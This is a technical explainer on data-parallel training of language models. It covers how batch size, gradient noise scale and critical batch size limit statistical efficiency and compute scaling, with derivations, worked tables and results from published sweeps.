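# Large Batches and Lost Learning: Statistical Efficiency in Data-Parallel Training and the Limits It Sets on Compute Scaling

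## Data-parallel training, batch size and the cost of a training step

Data-parallel training is a standard way to train a neural network on many chips. Each chip, or group of chips, holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the training text. The copies then combine their results, and all make the same change to their weights. The batch is the text used for one such change. Developers who add chips usually enlarge the batch too, but past a certain size, each extra piece of text adds less learning. A company can therefore double its chips, keep them all busy, and get much less than double the learning. The size of this loss matters for forecasting AI because much of the improvement in language models has come from larger training runs, and a run that must finish within a few months can grow only by using more chips at once.

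### One training step

A language model is a function with millions to trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for every possible next token. The loss measures how bad those predictions are, and it is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, showing how fast the loss changes as that parameter increases slightly.

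Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from a random sample of the data and moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The update is w ← w − ηg, where w is the weights, g is the estimated gradient and η is the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move. Adam, which most current optimizers are based on, also keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient and uses them to scale each parameter's update separately.

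One training step is all the work that goes into one such update. A forward pass runs the text through the model and computes the loss, and a backward pass works back through the layers to compute the gradient. A chip's memory usually holds only a fraction of the batch, so the chip repeats both passes on one portion after another, adds up the gradients, and then updates the weights once. In *The Life of a Token*, Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026) give figures for a model the size of GPT-2, with about 128 million parameters. One graphics processor (GPU) could hold 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens at a time and processed about 105,000 tokens per second. A batch of 524,288 tokens therefore took 16 rounds, or about five seconds, per weight update.

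When eight GPUs split the same batch, each starts with identical weights and processes 65,536 tokens in two rounds instead of sixteen, so the arithmetic takes about 0.6 seconds. Each GPU then has a different gradient, because it has processed different text. The GPUs average their gradients in an operation called an all-reduce, which gives every GPU the result. The gradient has one two-byte entry per parameter, so the GPUs have to combine 256 megabytes per step. Each GPU then applies the same update, so the eight copies of the weights are identical when the next step begins.

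Splitting the batch in this way does not change the result. The loss is an average over tokens, so averaging the gradients from eight equal shares gives the gradient for the whole batch. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) checked this with a batch cut into four shards, and the averaged gradient matched the single-device gradient to within 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, which is rounding error. Any inefficiency in learning from a large batch therefore comes from its size, and would be the same if a single chip processed the whole batch.

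### Dividing the text and dividing the model

Data parallelism divides the text. Large models do not fit in one chip's memory, so developers also divide the model, in three main ways.

Tensor parallelism splits the weight matrices inside each layer across chips, which then have to combine partial results several times per layer. In the GPT-2 example, split over eight GPUs, Avesani and colleagues report an exchange of about 50 megabytes as often as every 1.5 milliseconds, which only very fast links can carry.

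Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a consecutive block of layers. In the same example, each chip passes about 50 megabytes of output to the next, and the same amount comes back in the backward pass. Later chips would sit idle while the early layers ran, so engineers feed the batch through in small slices.

Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Different chips hold different experts, so tokens travel to their experts and back in every layer.

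Real training runs combine data, pipeline and tensor parallelism. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* describes Falcon-180B, which was trained on 4,096 GPUs with 64-way data, 8-way pipeline and 8-way tensor parallelism. Each data-parallel worker was therefore a group of 64 GPUs, and the batch was split only 64 ways.

### Shorter steps or larger batches

Suppose the developer in the GPT-2 example buys eight more GPUs. The developer could keep the batch at 524,288 tokens, so that each GPU handles 32,768 tokens and the arithmetic in each step takes half as long. Engineers call this strong scaling. With weak scaling, the developer instead keeps 65,536 tokens on every GPU and doubles the batch to 1,048,576. Each step takes as long as before, but the run processes its text in half as many steps.

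On paper both halve the training time. Communication breaks the tie. The arithmetic on each chip shrinks when its share of the batch shrinks, but the gradient it has to exchange stays the same size, since that depends only on the number of parameters. How To Scale Your Model's *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of an online textbook, has the calculation. Take a simplified layer with two weight matrices of n entries each, and let b be the tokens per chip, s the chip's speed in operations per second and v its network bandwidth in bytes per second. Then, for the backward pass,

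- arithmetic takes 8nb / s seconds;
- the gradient exchange takes 8n / v seconds.

Computation and the exchange can overlap, so the layer takes as long as the slower of them, and the chip stays busy only if b is greater than s / v. The n cancels, so this threshold on tokens per chip is the same for any layer size. For Google's TPU v5p chip it is about 2,550 tokens, or 850 if the exchange uses all three directions of the chip's network. At 850 tokens per chip, a full pod of 8,960 chips running pure data parallelism needs a batch of at least 7.6 million tokens, and each additional pod adds another 7.6 million.

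To use more chips without a larger batch, a training run has to split the model further, which makes each chip less efficient. Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training*, measured scaling with both fixed and growing batches, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on Nvidia H100 GPUs. With the batch fixed at 32 examples, and the best mix of parallelism they could find at each size, going from 2 to 32 eight-GPU machines cut the share of peak arithmetic in use from 40% to under 15%, so sixteen times the hardware gave less than six times the speed. With a fixed load per GPU and a growing batch, going from 128 to 2,048 GPUs cut the throughput of each GPU by 37%, so sixteen times the hardware gave about ten times the speed.

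The comparison is rough because a batch of 32 examples is tiny by the standards of a large run, and the two tests began at different cluster sizes. But when the same team kept the batch fixed at a more realistic size and went from 512 to 2,048 GPUs, utilization still dropped by more than 30%. Enlarging the batch keeps more of the hardware busy, though not all of it.

Increasing the batch size is also one of the simplest ways to use new hardware, according to Shallue, Lee and Antognini (2018) in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*. OpenAI's *How AI training scales* (2018) describes a range of small batch sizes in which doubling the batch means running twice the chips for half the time, so total compute stays the same. The range ends because a larger batch only removes noise from the gradient estimate, and eventually there is little noise left.

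### FLOP, tokens and steps

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. Compute is the total number of FLOP in a run. For a language model there is a simple approximation, used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) and in most work since:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The factor of six counts operations per parameter per token. The forward pass takes two, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass takes about twice as many, which adds four. The formula leaves out some of the computation in attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another, but this is usually small. For a mixture-of-experts model, the count includes only the active parameters, which are the ones a given token passes through.

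The token budget is the number of tokens the run will process in total, counting repeats. Divide it by the batch size and the result is the number of steps:

steps = tokens / batch size

Given a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models to find the split that gives the lowest loss. They concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion as compute increases. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens (20 per parameter), beat Gopher, which had four times the parameters and was trained on about the same compute. Earlier advice had been to use ten times the compute to train a model with 5.5 times the parameters on only 1.8 times the tokens.

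The rule of 20 tokens per parameter has held up reasonably well. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* that the parameter counts in the original analysis were ambiguous by as much as 15% for some models. They refitted the law under three interpretations of the counts and got a ratio close to 20 each time.

Substituting the rule into the compute formula gives compute = 120 × parameters². A run with 100 times the compute should therefore have ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens, and also ten times the steps if the batch size stays the same. Those steps must fit into the same few months, and this constraint causes the "latency wall" that Epoch AI expects to stop very large runs.

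Many developers now deliberately train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio minimizes loss for a given amount of training compute, but a company serving a model to millions of users also cares about the cost of running it, which is lower for a small model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Llama 3 8B, trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter. For the same compute, training a smaller model this way uses more tokens, which requires more steps or bigger batches.

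A recent example is Beam, a mixture-of-experts model from the company Reflection with 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active for any token. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A dense model trained with the same compute under the 20-token rule would have used about 3.3 trillion tokens, a seventh as many. Beam's first 3,547 steps used 178.53 billion tokens, or 50.3 million per step. At that batch size, the whole run takes about 473,000 steps. GPT-3 used batches of about 3.2 million tokens.

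### Hardware utilization and statistical efficiency

Hardware utilization is the share of the chips' peak arithmetic that a run uses. It equals the tokens processed per second times the FLOP per token, divided by the combined peak FLOP per second of all the chips. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends aiming above 40%. Beam reached 21% in steady running on 6,144 GPUs. At that rate the arithmetic alone would take about 13 days, but pretraining took 21.9 days because of crashes, slow restarts and some other use of the cluster.

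Statistical efficiency is the number of tokens needed to reach a target loss at the best small batch size, divided by the number needed at the batch size in use. If a model could reach a given loss with 1 trillion tokens in small batches but needs 1.25 trillion in large ones, statistical efficiency is 80%. The chips process the extra 0.25 trillion tokens at full speed, and all of that work is counted as useful when utilization is measured.

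In an invented example, two teams each train a 70-billion-parameter model to the same loss on 4,096 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. With small batches, reaching that loss takes 1.4 trillion tokens.

| | Large-batch team | Small-batch team |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size (tokens) | 40 million | 1 million |
| Tokens needed | 2.8 trillion | 1.4 trillion |
| Steps | 70,000 | 1,400,000 |
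| Time per step | 8.2 seconds | 0.41 seconds |
| Hardware utilization | 50% | 25% |
| Statistical efficiency | 50% | 100% |
| Total time | 6.6 days | 6.6 days |

The large-batch team keeps its chips twice as busy as the small-batch team but wastes half of their work. The small-batch team wastes no tokens, but it processes only about 240 per chip in each step, so its chips spend most of their time waiting for data from other chips. Both teams reach the same loss on the same day because training speed depends on the product of utilization and statistical efficiency, which is 25% for each team. If the large-batch team raised its utilization to 60% with an even larger batch, it would finish sooner only if its statistical efficiency stayed above about 42%.

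Utilization is also easier to measure than statistical efficiency. Engineers can read it off a running cluster within minutes. To calculate a run's statistical efficiency, they need to know how many tokens a small-batch run would have taken to reach the same loss, and for the largest models nobody wants to pay for that second run.

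## Why a larger batch teaches less per token

A larger batch gives a better estimate of the gradient, which lets the optimizer take a longer step, so the run needs fewer steps. But even a perfect gradient gives the slope only at the current weights, and the slope changes as the weights move. Past some batch size, extra tokens make the estimate more accurate than the optimizer needs for the longest step it can safely take. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) derived a formula for how much each token contributes at a given batch size, and later work still starts from it.

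### Noise in the gradient

Each token in a batch has its own gradient, and two tokens' gradients may have opposite signs for the same weight. Let G be the true gradient, the average over all the data, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the individual gradients, which measures how widely they scatter around G. If a batch holds B independent tokens, its averaged gradient g has mean G and covariance Σ/B. Using ten times as many tokens therefore cuts the variance by a factor of 10, but the typical error by a factor of only about 3.2.

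The 1/B rule assumes independent samples, but neighbouring tokens in a document are not independent. This seems to matter little for ordinary language-model training. When McCandlish and colleagues varied both the number and the length of the text sequences in a batch, the useful batch size depended mainly on the total number of tokens. The rule is less reliable in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own attempts at a task. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) explains that samples can be correlated and the data can shift during training, either of which can leave variation that a larger batch does not remove.

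### How much one step can gain

Suppose plain stochastic gradient descent takes one step of size η, so that the weights move by −ηg. The slope lowers the loss in proportion to the length of the step. Curvature works against this, because a step that is too long crosses the bottom of the valley and climbs the other side. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and it measures curvature in every direction. To second order,

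change in loss ≈ −η Gᵀg + (η²/2) gᵀHg

The next step is to average over all the batches the run might have sampled. The average of g is G, so the slope term becomes −η|G|². The curvature term contains g twice, and squared noise does not cancel, so it picks up an extra piece:

expected change = −η|G|² + (η²/2) × (GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B)

GᵀHG is the curvature along the true gradient, and tr(HΣ) is the noise summed over all directions, weighted by the curvature in each. Noise does harm only through curvature. On a perfectly even slope, random sideways steps would cancel out on average, but in a narrow valley nearly all of them lead uphill. The batch size appears only in the noise term, so a larger batch can shrink that term but doesn't change GᵀHG.

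The best step size comes from setting the derivative with respect to η to zero:

η_best = η_max / (1 + B_noise/B), where η_max = |G|² / GᵀHG and B_noise = tr(HΣ) / GᵀHG

Putting this back into the expected change gives the most that one step can achieve:

progress per step = maximum progress / (1 + B_noise/B)

Maximum progress is what a step with the exact gradient would achieve, |G|⁴ / (2GᵀHG). B_noise is the gradient noise scale, the batch size at which noise reduces a step's progress as much as curvature along the gradient does. For a model with a single weight, H cancels and the noise scale is the variance of the individual gradients divided by the square of their average. A noise scale of 10 million tokens would then mean that the standard deviation of individual gradients is about 3,200 times the size of their average, so one token gives almost no information about which way to move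 the weight.

When the batch is much smaller than the noise scale, progress per step is nearly proportional to the batch size B, because gradient noise keeps the best step short. Two successive steps on separate batches move the weights to almost the same place as one step of twice the length on both batches combined, so a developer can merge them and halve the number of steps while using almost no extra tokens.

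When the batch is much larger than the noise scale, progress per step hardly changes with B. Two random batches of that size would have nearly identical gradients, so the second adds almost no information. Curvature now limits progress, because the gradient changes over a step of length η_max. The optimizer then needs the gradient at the new weights, but a larger batch only measures the old gradient more precisely.

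Dividing progress per step by B gives progress per token, which is proportional to 1/(B + B_noise). Relative to a very small batch, the efficiency is 1/(1 + B/B_noise). The table shows the effect for a noise scale of 10 million tokens and a stretch of training that would take 1,000 steps with exact gradients.

| Batch size (tokens) | Progress per step, share of maximum | Progress per token, share of maximum | Steps needed | Tokens needed |
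|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 9% | 91% | 11,000 | 11 billion |
| 10 million | 50% | 50% | 2,000 | 20 billion |
| 100 million | 91% | 9% | 1,100 | 110 billion |

Increasing the batch from 1 million to 10 million tokens takes ten times as many chips (at a constant load per chip) and makes training 5.5 times as fast, but uses 1.8 times as many tokens. The next tenfold increase makes training only 1.8 times as fast and uses 5.5 times as many tokens. Efficiency declines gradually, with no threshold at which waste begins. Even the 1-million-token batch uses 10% more tokens than the minimum.

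### From one step to a whole run

The same reasoning extends to a full run. One step with the exact gradient achieves as much as 1 + B_noise/B steps with a batch of B. If a run would need S_min steps with exact gradients, then with a batch of B it needs

S = S_min × (1 + B_noise/B) steps

D = S × B = S_min × (B_noise + B) tokens

The fewest tokens that could ever suffice, D_min, is S_min × B_noise, which the run approaches as B shrinks. Dividing each quantity by its minimum and subtracting one gives B_noise/B for steps and B/B_noise for tokens. Their product is always one:

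(S/S_min − 1) × (D/D_min − 1) = 1

This is the trade-off curve, a hyperbola. A run can come close to the fewest steps, S_min, or the fewest tokens, D_min, but moving closer to one takes it further from the other. The critical batch size, B_crit, is D_min/S_min, and a run at that batch size takes twice the minimum steps and twice the minimum tokens. In the derivation, B_crit equals the noise scale. Researchers measure B_crit by fitting the curve to complete training runs and the noise scale from gradient statistics, so comparing the two tests the theory.

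Written for tokens alone, the curve becomes the overhead formula:

D = D_min × (1 + B/B_crit)

The token overhead is B/B_crit. It is 5% at a twentieth of the critical batch size, 20% at a fifth, 100% at the critical batch size and 300% at three times that. Doubling the batch size from B_crit cuts the number of steps by 25% but uses 50% more tokens.

McCandlish and colleagues tested this on image classification, image generation, language modelling and video games, tuning the learning rate separately for each batch size. The curve fit most of the tasks closely. Critical batch sizes ran from about 20 images, for a small network that learned to reproduce pictures of house numbers, to more than 10 million observations, for an agent playing Dota 2. The noise scale predicted them to within about a factor of ten, which is impressive over so wide a range but imprecise for choosing between a 5-million-token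 and a 20-million-token batch. For language models, there is better evidence for the shape of the curve. In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) trained about 400 language models, with 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters, and found that the formula fit well across model sizes and target losses, except at very small batches.

### Where the derivation departs from real training

The fit is a little surprising, since McCandlish and colleagues wrote of the "many unfounded assumptions" in their argument. The argument assumes plain gradient descent, a loss that is quadratic near the current weights, a perfectly tuned step size and, when extended to a full run, a constant noise scale.

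Nobody trains a large language model with plain gradient descent. Most developers use Adam, and some now use Muon, which rescales the update to each weight matrix as a whole. Naganuma, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Batch Sizes Using Non-Euclidean Gradient Noise Scales*, redid the derivation for simplified relatives of both. Adam's relative is sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Here noise does a different kind of damage. The average of many noisy signs is not the sign of the average, so the direction itself is biased, and the bound on the error shrinks only as 1/√B. The progress they can guarantee per step is proportional to

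(1 − √(B_sign/B))²

where B_sign is a noise scale built from the gradient's absolute values instead of its squares. At four times B_sign a step is guaranteed 25% of the maximum, and at a hundred times 81%. The formula for plain gradient descent gives 80% and 99% at the same multiples of its own noise scale. Returns would then fade more slowly as the batch grows. But the sign-descent formula is a lower bound and guarantees nothing at all for batches below B_sign, so it does not refute the hyperbola, which also fit runs that used Adam. It does suggest that the ordinary noise scale is the wrong quantity to track with these optimizers. In a test on a 160-million-parameter model trained with sign descent, Naganuma and colleagues got more efficient training by adjusting the batch size to the sign version.

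The quadratic approximation is probably harmless in itself, since each update moves the weights only slightly. The larger problem is that taking the best single step each time doesn't make for a good run. McCandlish and colleagues report that an optimizer that follows the nearly exact gradient and always picks the best step length makes fast progress for a few steps and then almost stalls. This is probably because a few very steep directions dominate the gradient, so the weights bounce between the walls of a narrow valley instead of moving along it. In their runs with a fixed learning rate, the typical update settled at about twice the best length for a single step. In the quadratic model, a step of exactly twice the best length gains nothing, yet these runs kept learning, so the model is wrong about what an individual step achieves. The comparison between batch sizes does hold up, but the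 support for it comes from experiments.

Comparing batch sizes without retuning the learning rate can make large batches look three times as wasteful as they are. In the worked example, a developer who goes from 1 million to 10 million tokens per batch should raise the learning rate 5.5 times. Otherwise, each step makes 17% of the maximum progress instead of 50%, and the same stretch of training takes about 6,050 steps and 60 billion tokens instead of 2,000 steps and 20 billion tokens. But when Bergsma and colleagues raised the learning rate along with the batch size, they hit a maximum above which the loss spiked and never recovered. At their largest batch, about 16.5 million tokens, they got a lower loss by adjusting weight decay, a setting that steadily pulls the weights towards zero.

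The learning rate also changes the noise scale. In two of their tasks, McCandlish and colleagues cut the ratio of learning rate to batch size sixteenfold for part of a run. The noise scale rose sixteenfold, then fell back to roughly its old value when they restored the settings. With a small learning rate, the weights settle closer to a minimum of the loss, where the average gradient is small but gradients still vary widely between examples. *OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a public collection of noise-scale measurements from 433 training runs, found the same dependence in modern architectures. For one language model, raising the learning rate by factors of 8 and 16 changed the measured noise scale by nearly a factor of ten. But well-tuned runs followed almost the same noise-scale path even when their batch sizes differed sixteenfold. A critical batch size therefore applies to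 a particular model and dataset trained with well-tuned settings.

A constant noise scale is plainly false. In the small language model that McCandlish and colleagues trained on a corpus of a billion words, it was about 1,000 tokens at the start and averaged 150,000 over the run. Fortunately the trade-off curve does not need it to be constant. If each of the S_min exact-gradient steps has its own noise scale, adding up the steps and tokens gives

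S = S_min + D_min/B

D = D_min + B × S_min

where D_min is now the sum of all those noise scales. These equations describe the same hyperbola as before, and B_crit is the average noise scale over the run.

B_crit is an average over the whole run, so efficiency can differ widely between stages. If the noise scale is 2 million tokens for the first half of a run's exact-gradient steps and 18 million for the second half, B_crit is 10 million. A constant batch of 10 million tokens then gives 50% efficiency overall, but only 17% in the first half and 64% in the second. This is a reason to start a run with small batches and enlarge them later, which several developers do. *LIBRA* (2026), a paper on adjusting batch size and parallelism during training, lists Meta's Llama 3, which went from 4 million to 16 million tokens per batch, and MiniMax-01, which went from 16 million to 128 million.

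### Why the noise scale rises as the loss falls

If the loss curves equally in all directions, H drops out of the noise scale and leaves a simpler ratio:

B_simple = tr(Σ) / |G|²

This is the total variance of the individual gradients divided by the squared length of their average. Real losses do not curve equally in all directions, and Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, treat the ratio as a useful intuition, not an exact estimate of the critical batch size. Aach and colleagues found that it underestimated the critical batch size for language and image-generation models and overestimated it for image classification. The ratio still explains the trend well.

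Early in training, most tokens in the batch push the weights the same way. A new language model gives common and rare words similar probabilities, and almost any page of text is enough to correct that. The average gradient is therefore large compared with the scatter of the individual gradients, and a small batch is enough to estimate the right direction. Later, the model has learned what all text has in common, and the remaining errors involve rarer things, such as a name or a piece of syntax from one programming language. Each token's gradient then concerns something different, so the gradients mostly cancel and their average shrinks, while the scatter stays roughly as large. If the average gradient halves and the scatter does not change, the noise scale quadruples.

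In OpenAI's experiments the noise scale typically rose tenfold or more over a run. OpenAI illustrates why with an image classifier, which may learn edges and textures first and only later combine them into cats and dogs. A handful of photographs contains every kind of edge, but it takes many more to cover the variety of cats. Harder tasks also have larger noise scales, for a similar reason. The simple ratio averaged 900 images for recognizing handwritten digits and 30,000 for ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs.

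The number of parameters has little direct effect on the noise scale, because the variance and the squared gradient are both sums over all the weights and model size roughly cancels in their ratio. McCandlish and colleagues found about the same noise scale at the same loss in language models of three sizes. The bigger models ended with a larger noise scale, but only because they reached a lower loss. Aach and colleagues found the same for transformers with 22 million to 1 billion parameters. On this account a better model can use a larger batch, which is the main reason to expect the useful batch size to grow as training runs get larger.

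### A best batch of one example

Progress per token is proportional to 1/(B + B_noise), so it falls with every token added to the batch. In theory, the most efficient batch is therefore a single example, but many experiments have found that very small batches do worse than medium ones. Bergsma and colleagues trained a 610-million-parameter model on 12.1 billion tokens at eight batch sizes, tuning the weight decay for each. The loss was lowest, 2.563, at a batch size of about 516,000 tokens. It rose to 2.891 at 16.5 million tokens, as expected, but it was also slightly higher, 2.579, at 129,000. They were unsure why, and suggested that other settings, such as those of Adam's running averages, might need adjusting at very small batches.

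Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, tested that idea down to a batch of one. Adam's decay rate, β₂, controls how quickly old gradients fade from its running average of squared gradients. At the common value of 0.95, a gradient's influence halves after about 13.5 updates. With batches of 512 sequences of 512 tokens each, that half-life is about 3.5 million tokens. With one sequence per batch, it is only about 7,000, so Adam scales its updates by an average over very little text. Their remedy is to keep the half-life constant in tokens, which for a batch of one means a β₂ of about 0.9999.

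With the decay rates and learning rate tuned for each batch size, the problem disappeared. A 30-million-parameter model trained on 600 million tokens did best at the smallest batch with all four optimizers tested, and at that size plain gradient descent was competitive with Adam. GPT-2 reached about the same lowest loss at a batch of 1 as at 512. In a repeat of an earlier experiment, where medium batches had beaten both very small and very large ones, slowing the decay was enough to make the small batches competitive.

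This is good evidence that the penalty for small batches comes mostly from how people set up Adam. Bergsma and colleagues kept β₂ at 0.95 throughout, which fits that explanation. Theory still leaves some doubt, because the lower bound for sign descent guarantees the most progress per token at a batch of four times B_sign, since the averaging has to happen before the optimizer takes the sign. But a lower bound cannot show that smaller batches are actually worse, and the Adam results suggest that they need not be. The largest model in the small-batch tests had 1.3 billion parameters, and a frontier-scale run with a batch of one would take far too long to try.

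In theory, such a small batch also gains almost nothing, because with a critical batch size of 10 million tokens, a batch of 100,000 already wastes only 1% of its tokens. Marek and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest batch that keeps the hardware at full throughput. That may be a few sequences on a single GPU, but it is at least 7.6 million tokens on the TPU pod described earlier.

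## How scaling efficiency is defined and measured

Whether a batch of 7.6 million tokens is too large for a particular run depends on how many extra tokens the run needs at that batch size. Researchers measure this by training the same model to the same loss at several batch sizes and counting the tokens each run uses. They convert these counts into ratios and thresholds in different ways, so two groups' definitions of "critical batch size" can give values that differ fivefold.

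### Tokens, steps and the gain from doubling

For a given model, dataset and target loss, the steps to target, S(B), are the weight updates that a run with batch size B needs to reach the target. The run uses D(B) = B × S(B) tokens. With D_min, as before, the fewest tokens that could suffice,

- statistical efficiency = D_min / D(B)
- token overhead = D(B) / D_min − 1
- speed-up per doubling = S(B) / S(2B)

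An overhead of 25% is therefore the same as an efficiency of 80%. The speed-up per doubling is 2 × D(B) / D(2B), which equals two only if the larger batch needs no extra tokens. Two runs are enough to measure it because it does not depend on D_min. A developer who doubles both the chips and the batch size, and keeps the time per step the same, gets the same speed-up in training time.

Bergsma and colleagues report such a pair of runs for their largest model, which has 3.3 billion parameters. With 2,016 sequences of 2,048 tokens per batch (4.1 million tokens), it reached a loss of 2.1688 after 76.5 billion tokens. With twice the batch size, it reached almost the same loss, 2.1695, after 99.8 billion. Doubling the batch size therefore reduced the number of steps from about 18,500 to 12,100, a speed-up of 1.53, but used 30% more tokens.

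Under the standard trade-off curve, all of these ratios depend only on the batch size as a multiple of B_crit:

| B / B_crit | Tokens / D_min | Steps / S_min | Statistical efficiency | Speed-up from doubling B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 6 | 83% | 1.71 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 67% | 1.50 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 50% | 1.33 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 33% | 1.20 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.25 | 20% | 1.11 |

Going from half the critical batch size to four times it takes eight times the chips and makes the run 2.4 times as fast.

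A measured speed-up also gives an estimate of B_crit. For the 3.3-billion-parameter model, Bergsma and colleagues solved the curve for the B_crit that gives the ratio between the two token counts, and got 4,610 sequences, or 9.4 million tokens. This estimate is sensitive to small changes in the counts, which were 23 and 30 tokens per parameter. If the larger batch had needed 29, the estimate would have been about 5,700 sequences, and if it had needed 31, about 3,800.

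### Four thresholds

The doubled token count that defines B_crit is a convention, and another level of waste would serve as well.

Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, use a stricter threshold. They start from the batch size that gives the lowest loss for a fixed number of tokens, and calculate how many steps a larger batch would need if scaling were perfect. Their critical batch size, the 20% batch size or B_20, is the largest that needs at most 20% more steps than perfect scaling would. On the standard curve, B_20 is about a fifth of B_crit, and doubling the batch size from there still makes the run 1.71 times as fast.

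Bergsma and colleagues multiply B_20 by five to compare it with their own figures. That is accurate only when the reference batch is very small, because the reference run has some overhead of its own. Zhang and colleagues used a reference of 256 sequences of 512 tokens, and in their fit

B_20 = B_crit/5 + 1.2 × reference batch

Multiplying a B_20 of 1,024 sequences by five gives a B_crit of 5,120, but the fit gives about 3,580. The difference matters for small models and disappears when B_20 is in the millions of tokens.

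The optimal batch size is the one that gives the lowest final loss for a fixed model and token budget. A developer with idle chips may still prefer a larger batch, accepting a slightly higher loss for the same number of tokens to finish sooner. The optimal batch size is also hard to locate, because loss barely changes over a wide range of small batches.

The maximum stable batch size is the largest batch that can still reach a given loss, whatever the overhead. The standard curve has no such limit, because every batch size on it eventually reaches the target. Real runs can fail when high learning rates cause loss spikes, so the limit depends heavily on the optimizer and its settings. A single failed run does not establish the limit, because it may only have had too few steps.

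The smaller-batch run of the 3.3-billion-parameter model has a statistical efficiency of 70%, but it is below the critical batch size under one definition and above it under another. Its batch of 2,016 sequences is 44% of B_crit, well below critical as Bergsma and colleagues use the term. Under the stricter definition, the critical batch size is B_20, which is about 920 sequences for this model, so the run's batch is more than twice the critical size.

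### Direct sweeps and the problem of the schedule

The direct way to measure efficiency is to train at a range of batch sizes, usually each double the last, and try several learning rates at each one. The researcher regularly measures the model's loss on held-out text and records how many tokens the model has trained on when this validation loss first reaches the target. The result for each batch size is the lowest token count across its learning rates. Even eight batch sizes with five learning rates each require 40 runs.

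The learning rate also has to change during a run, usually rising over a short warm-up and then falling gradually, often to zero. The final decline reduces the loss considerably. To set this schedule, developers need to know in advance how many steps the run will take, which is what the sweep is supposed to find out. McCandlish and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping the learning rate constant, but Bergsma and colleagues object that this does not produce competitive models.

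Zhang and colleagues kept the constant learning rate but evaluated a running average of the model's recent weights instead of the latest weights. Averaging removes much of the noise that a declining learning rate would remove, and the run can continue until it reaches the target. They trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters on web text. For each model size, the target was the loss that the reference batch reached after about 20 tokens per parameter.

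Their averaging method did slightly worse than a conventional declining schedule at small batches and better above about 520,000 tokens. A sweep that uses averaging should therefore find large batches more efficient than a sweep with the usual schedule.

Bergsma and colleagues keep the declining schedule and work out the token count indirectly:

1. For each batch size, train several models to completion with different token budgets, each with its own full schedule.
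2. Fit a curve to the final losses at that batch size, L = E + c × D^(−β), where D is the token budget and E, c and β are fitted constants. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data.
3. Read off the number of tokens at which each curve crosses the target loss.
4. Fit the trade-off curve to these token counts and the matching step counts, and take B_crit = D_min / S_min.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the curve for a small batch is L = 1.9 + 1.4 × D^(−0.3), with D in billions of tokens, and that the curve for a large batch has a coefficient of 1.6 instead of 1.4. A target loss of 2.5 then takes 16.9 billion tokens with the small batch and 26.3 billion with the large one, an overhead of 56%.

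This method works with any optimizer or schedule, and the same runs can be used for many target losses. Bergsma and colleagues found that it needs at least three token budgets per batch size and is reliable only for targets within the range of losses they had observed. It also takes a lot of compute. For the 610-million-parameter model alone, they trained at 23 combinations of batch size and token budget and tried several weight decay values for most of them.

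### A sweep with 610 million parameters

The results are most complete for the budget of 12.1 billion tokens. Every batch size trained on the same number of tokens, so the largest batch took the fewest steps. The table gives the final validation loss with default settings, with only the learning rate tuned, and with only the weight decay tuned.

| Sequences per batch | Tokens per batch | Steps | Default settings | Learning rate tuned | Weight decay tuned |
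|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 0.13 million | 94,000 | 2.595 | 2.583 | 2.579 |
| 126 | 0.26 million | 47,000 | 2.570 | 2.570 | 2.565 |
| 252 | 0.52 million | 23,400 | 2.563 | 2.563 | 2.563 |
| 504 | 1.0 million | 11,700 | 2.573 | 2.571 | 2.570 |
| 1,008 | 2.1 million | 5,900 | 2.599 | 2.597 | 2.592 |
| 2,016 | 4.1 million | 2,900 | 2.649 | 2.625 | 2.637 |
| 4,032 | 8.3 million | 1,500 | 2.755 | 2.754 | 2.733 |
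| 8,064 | 16.5 million | 730 | 2.923 | 2.923 | 2.891 |

The optimal batch size is 252 sequences, but by a small margin. With tuned weight decay, the loss at 126 sequences was only 0.002 higher, and when Bergsma and colleagues repeated runs of a smaller model with different random seeds, the standard deviation of the loss was as high as 0.003. Each doubling beyond 252 raises the loss by more than the one before, from 0.007 for the first doubling to 0.158 for the last.

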